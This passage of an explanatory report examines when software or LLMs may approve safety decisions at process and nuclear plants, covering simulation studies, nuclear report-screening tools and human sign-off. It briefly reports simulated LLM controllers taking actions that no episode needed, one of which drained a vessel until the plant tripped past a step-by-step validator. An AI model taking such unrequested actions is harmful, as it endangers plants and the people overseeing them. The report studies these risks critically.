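This is an impressive result for models with no training on the task, but a fixed table of rules with the same summary and available actions also kept the plant within limits. Sonnet 5 at high effort was better at diagnosis, naming the fault in all 15 dangerous episodes, while the rule table named it in only two. An episode counted as correct if any of the model's successive diagnoses was right, and its final diagnoses were less accurate. Operators who only want to avoid trips could use the rules, which are cheaper and easier to test. The model's diagnosis would be more useful to whoever has to repair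 the fault.

Across the four configurations, the LLMs also acted in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no action. Forty-one of these interventions did no harm, but in the other, GLM-5.2 treated a self-correcting disturbance as a compound fault, and its corrections drained a vessel until the plant tripped. The validator accepted every step because each one was acceptable on its own. The other two trips followed wrong diagnoses, one of which replaced a correct one. Caution also had a downside, since in the dangerous episodes Sonnet 5 at high effort ran one of the feeds about 19% below the level that the engineers' controls maintained.

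When Alhazmi switched the validator off, Sonnet 5 at high effort again stayed within limits in all 39 episodes. Alhazmi concludes that the good decisions came from the model, not the validator. That seems right, but it also makes the experiment weak evidence that a validator would stop a dangerous action. The short list of permitted actions stayed in force throughout and may have been the more important safeguard.

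The LLM depended heavily on its summary. One version listed the target and measured grades but not the difference between them. With that version, the model did nothing in all three runs of one scenario, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. Adding the difference to the summary solved the problem.

Alhazmi tested the models only in simulation and did not compare them with human operators. Every dangerous episode had a solution that engineers had already built and left switched off, so the results do not cover problems that nobody had prepared for. By the formula for planted faults, 39 successes in a row would rule out a failure rate above about 7% if the episodes were independent, but they may not have been independent because each scenario appeared three times.

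### Recovering from a known fault

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, gave LLM agents a narrower task. Other software identified what had failed and passed this to the agents. One agent chose the state the plant should move to, and another chose the commands. A simulation and a set of fixed checks tested the plan before any command reached the simulated plant. If the agents ran out of attempts, a fallback took over.

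On a simulated reactor, GPT-4.1-mini produced an acceptable plan in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. (The paper's discussion reports 100% success for GPT-4.1-mini in all scenarios, which its own reactor results contradict.) Both models are well behind current ones, so the kind of error is more informative than the rate. In a second simulation, of a unit that mixes liquids, GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that it needed, but it often switched on the main pump when that pump was degraded. Checks can block a bad plan but can't be relied on to correct it, since their feedback led to a correct plan in only 44% of the runs that needed correcting.

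The simulation could also only test plans against faults that engineers had already modelled, so a plan for a new kind of fault might pass every check and still be wrong.

Industrial pilot projects have been more cautious. At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, Honeywell is testing a tool that predicts alarms on a delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. The tool only advises, and the operators decide what to do. BIC Magazine, a trade publication, reports that the tool forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. That is useful warning, but the magazine doesn't say how many false alarms the tool raised or how many events it missed. A site would need both figures before letting such a tool act on its own predictions.

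### Software that closes safety questions at nuclear plants

Some nuclear plants already let software give a kind of sign-off. Their staff report problems through a corrective action program, for everything from a cracked sidewalk to potentially unsafe operating conditions, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, a page from NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade body. People then screen each report to decide how serious it is and who should deal with it. Deciding that a report needs no further review is a kind of sign-off because it settles a safety question, even though it doesn't operate any equipment.

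Idaho National Laboratory's MIRACLE tool gives a confidence score for whether a report describes a "condition adverse to quality", which includes problems that could affect safety. A site still has to decide what to do with the score. *CAP Automation and Informed Inspection Preparation Project* (Alvey, Al Rashdan and Hodges, 2021) presents a scheme from the nuclear operator Exelon and its partners.

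| Probability that the issue is significant | What happens to the report |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | No further review |
| 50% to 80% | A system engineer reviews it |
| Above 80% | A committee reviews it |

On test data, the model missed 2% of the real issues, and 20% of its warnings were false. A simpler version that used only a neural network missed 6%, but only 3% of its warnings were false. Suppose 200 of 100,000 reports describe a real issue, close to the proportion of adverse reports in Exelon's data. The full model would then miss four and raise about 49 false warnings, while the simpler one would miss 12 and raise about six. Catching eight more real issues is worth 43 more false warnings if an engineer can dismiss each false one in an hour. But under this scheme nobody would look at a missed issue that scored below 50%.

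Overall accuracy would hide all of this. As Alvey and colleagues point out, software that never found an issue would be 99.8% accurate.

EPRI surveyed utilities that had tried automated screening but did not name them. Utility G receives about 20,000 reports a year. Its software only made recommendations for a long period before the utility let it screen about 20% of reports alone. The utility reported 100% accuracy on the severity of those reports. Utility D's software set the priority correctly in 96.9% of cases but the severity in only 83.1%, and the plant still used it to eliminate the screening group's meeting. Utility E reached about 79% accuracy and judged that too low to automate.

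The utilities supplied or published these figures themselves. A contractor, Nuclearn, wrote the guide, which advises readers to consider hiring a contractor or vendor. The systems date from 2022 or earlier, so newer models would probably do better. The 100% figure is hard to interpret because EPRI found no specific quality-control methods at any of the utilities, and an error in a report that nobody rechecks does not count against the software.

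EPRI estimates, from experience rather than measurement, that people make 95–99% of these decisions correctly, and argues that a site should hold software to that standard instead of expecting perfection. This is reasonable, because the threshold formula counts every software error as an additional one, although a person would have made some of the same errors. But overall accuracy doesn't show how serious the errors are. Software that matched people at 97% would still be a bad replacement if it got every report of a cracked sidewalk right and half the serious reports wrong.

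Errors also accumulate when one request needs several decisions. If software makes each decision correctly 95% of the time, it gets three decisions all right in 86% of cases. A bypass form can easily contain ten decisions, and the software would get all ten right in 60% of cases.

### What a human approver adds

Sutton, in *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety*, describes AI as helpful but not authoritative. A HAZOP team must validate any cause that it overlooked and a tool found, and operations management must formally accept any operating procedure that a tool writes from rough notes. The professional remains responsible and cannot delegate that responsibility to a machine. Sutton suggests asking whether you would sign the AI's work if you knew that an experienced investigator would review it after an accident.

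A person can be responsible for a decision without making it, by being responsible for the rule behind it. The engineer who set a tank's trip point is responsible for it, even if the valve closes while the engineer is asleep. In the same way, a manager could be responsible for a rule that lets software accept identical spare parts.

The approver's knowledge of the site, such as which deliveries foam, is a stronger argument for human sign-off. Even Alhazmi, who argues for giving LLMs more authority, writes that an operator's familiarity with the plant is most valuable where the plant behaves differently from the simulator. An approver can also refuse because the operator looks too tired to watch the level all night, which no form covers. An approver who climbs to the tank roof also has evidence independent of the tool.

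Liability gives approvers a personal reason to check carefully, though after Deepwater Horizon the courts punished the company much more severely than the men who accepted the test result.

One reply is that many approvers do not use these advantages. An operator at Deer Park thought people often ticked the box for conflicting work without thinking about it. Human approvers also get tired, unlike software. EPRI Journal (2025) describes analysts who work through miles of nuclear inspection data in shifts around the clock, and quotes an EPRI technical leader who says it makes a difference whether they are at the start or the end of a shift.

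A supervisor's signature may protect the company more than the plant. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A supervisor with 40 minutes to sign 20 permits written by an AI tool is in this position.

Both replies are convincing criticisms of approvals that exist only on paper, but neither shows that software would judge the request better. A site can respond by giving the approver enough time, access to the plant and clear authority to refuse. If a decision does not need a person, the site can instead remove the signature and name someone responsible for the software's rules. Keeping the signature without the check is worse than either option, because other people will rely on the signature.

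### Six questions about each decision

A single permit contains several decisions, and they do not all need the same approver. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) divided nuclear work management, from screening a request to the follow-up after the job, into individual decisions and actions. It estimated the staff time for each, to find the steps that would benefit most from automation. The same division is useful for safety, with different questions:

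- **Can someone reverse the decision before it does harm?** An operator can change a setpoint back. Nobody can quickly close a flange that has burst open.
- **Can a fixed rule check it?** The age of a gas sample is a subtraction. Whether a compensating measure is adequate is a judgement.
- **Does someone have to look at the plant?** If so, software cannot approve alone unless an instrument provides the same evidence.
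- **Is the case familiar?** The published tests of LLM control mostly cover problems for which engineers had prepared an answer.
- **Has the site measured the error rate, and is it low enough?** A trip has a calculated PFD, but few AI tools have anything comparable. To show that 99.98% of the software's bypass approvals were right, a site would have to recheck about 15,000 of them and find no error. At 1,000 requests a year, that would take 15 years.
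- **If the software is wrong, does an independent protection remain?** Alhazmi's LLM worked underneath trips that it could not switch off. A bypass removes the trip itself.

Software should approve alone only if all six answers are favourable. If a fixed rule can show that a request is bad but not that it is good, software may refuse the request, but only a person may approve it. A person should make all other decisions. If the case is unusual, or a mistake would remove a protection or be hard to reverse, that person should write down their own questions before seeing any AI output. Otherwise, the AI can help from the start.

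| Decision | Who decides | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Close the inlet valve at the trip point | Software alone | Fixed rule, with no time to ask |
| Move a setpoint within tested limits | Software alone, after a trial at the site | Reversible, and the trips stay in place |
| Send a report of a cracked path to the repair queue | Software alone, with regular samples | An error is cheap and easy to correct |
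| Accept a spare with exactly the specified part number | Software alone | Fixed rule, and a test follows the installation |
| Start hot work, given the age of the gas sample | Software may refuse only | The record does not show where the tester held the detector |
| Start up after a change, given its list of conditions | Software may refuse only | A complete list does not prove that the plant is ready |
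| Issue a permit for a familiar, low-hazard job | Person with AI help | Someone still has to visit the site |
| Close a report about safety equipment without action | Person with AI help | Serious cases are rare, and a miss ends the search |
| Bypass a safety interlock | Person first | Removes a protection |
| Replace the float switch with an ultrasonic device | Person first | Depends on how this tank behaves |
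| Accept a root cause | Person first | No fixed rule, and models sound too certain |

An ordinary program can usually make the decisions in the first column, which are those that software makes alone. CISA and its partners advise against using LLMs for safety decisions, and where a fixed rule is enough, an LLM adds a source of error for no benefit.

The law overrides the table wherever it requires a person to give an approval, as it does for entry to a hazardous confined space. The requirement may also be implied. Nuclear Engineering International reports that US regulatory guides imply that only certified professionals may carry out certain radiation-safety tasks.

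Software can also reject some requests that would otherwise go to a person. For the tank's bypass, it could reject a form that gives no time limit or names a compensating measure already in use elsewhere. A request that passes these checks still needs the approver's full attention, and the screen should not mark it "safe".

### Moving a decision from a person to software

EPRI recommends introducing the software in stages. At first the software only makes recommendations, and people still decide every case. It then decides only the cases where its confidence score is highest, and the site slowly raises that share as results come in. Nuclear plants will probably have people decide the most critical reports at every stage, because these reports are complex and the software has few past examples to learn from.

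Even after the software takes over, people should keep screening a random sample of the cases it would otherwise decide, without knowing which cases are in the sample. This measures the software's error rate and supplies new training examples, which are needed because software that learns from its own past decisions becomes more confident in its mistakes.

The site also needs a rule for when to return a decision from software to a person. EPRI warns that renaming a department or a piece of equipment can make screening software less accurate, although a human screener would adapt quickly. If the site renumbers its tanks or the supplier changes the model, a person should take over the decision until new samples show that the error rate has not risen.
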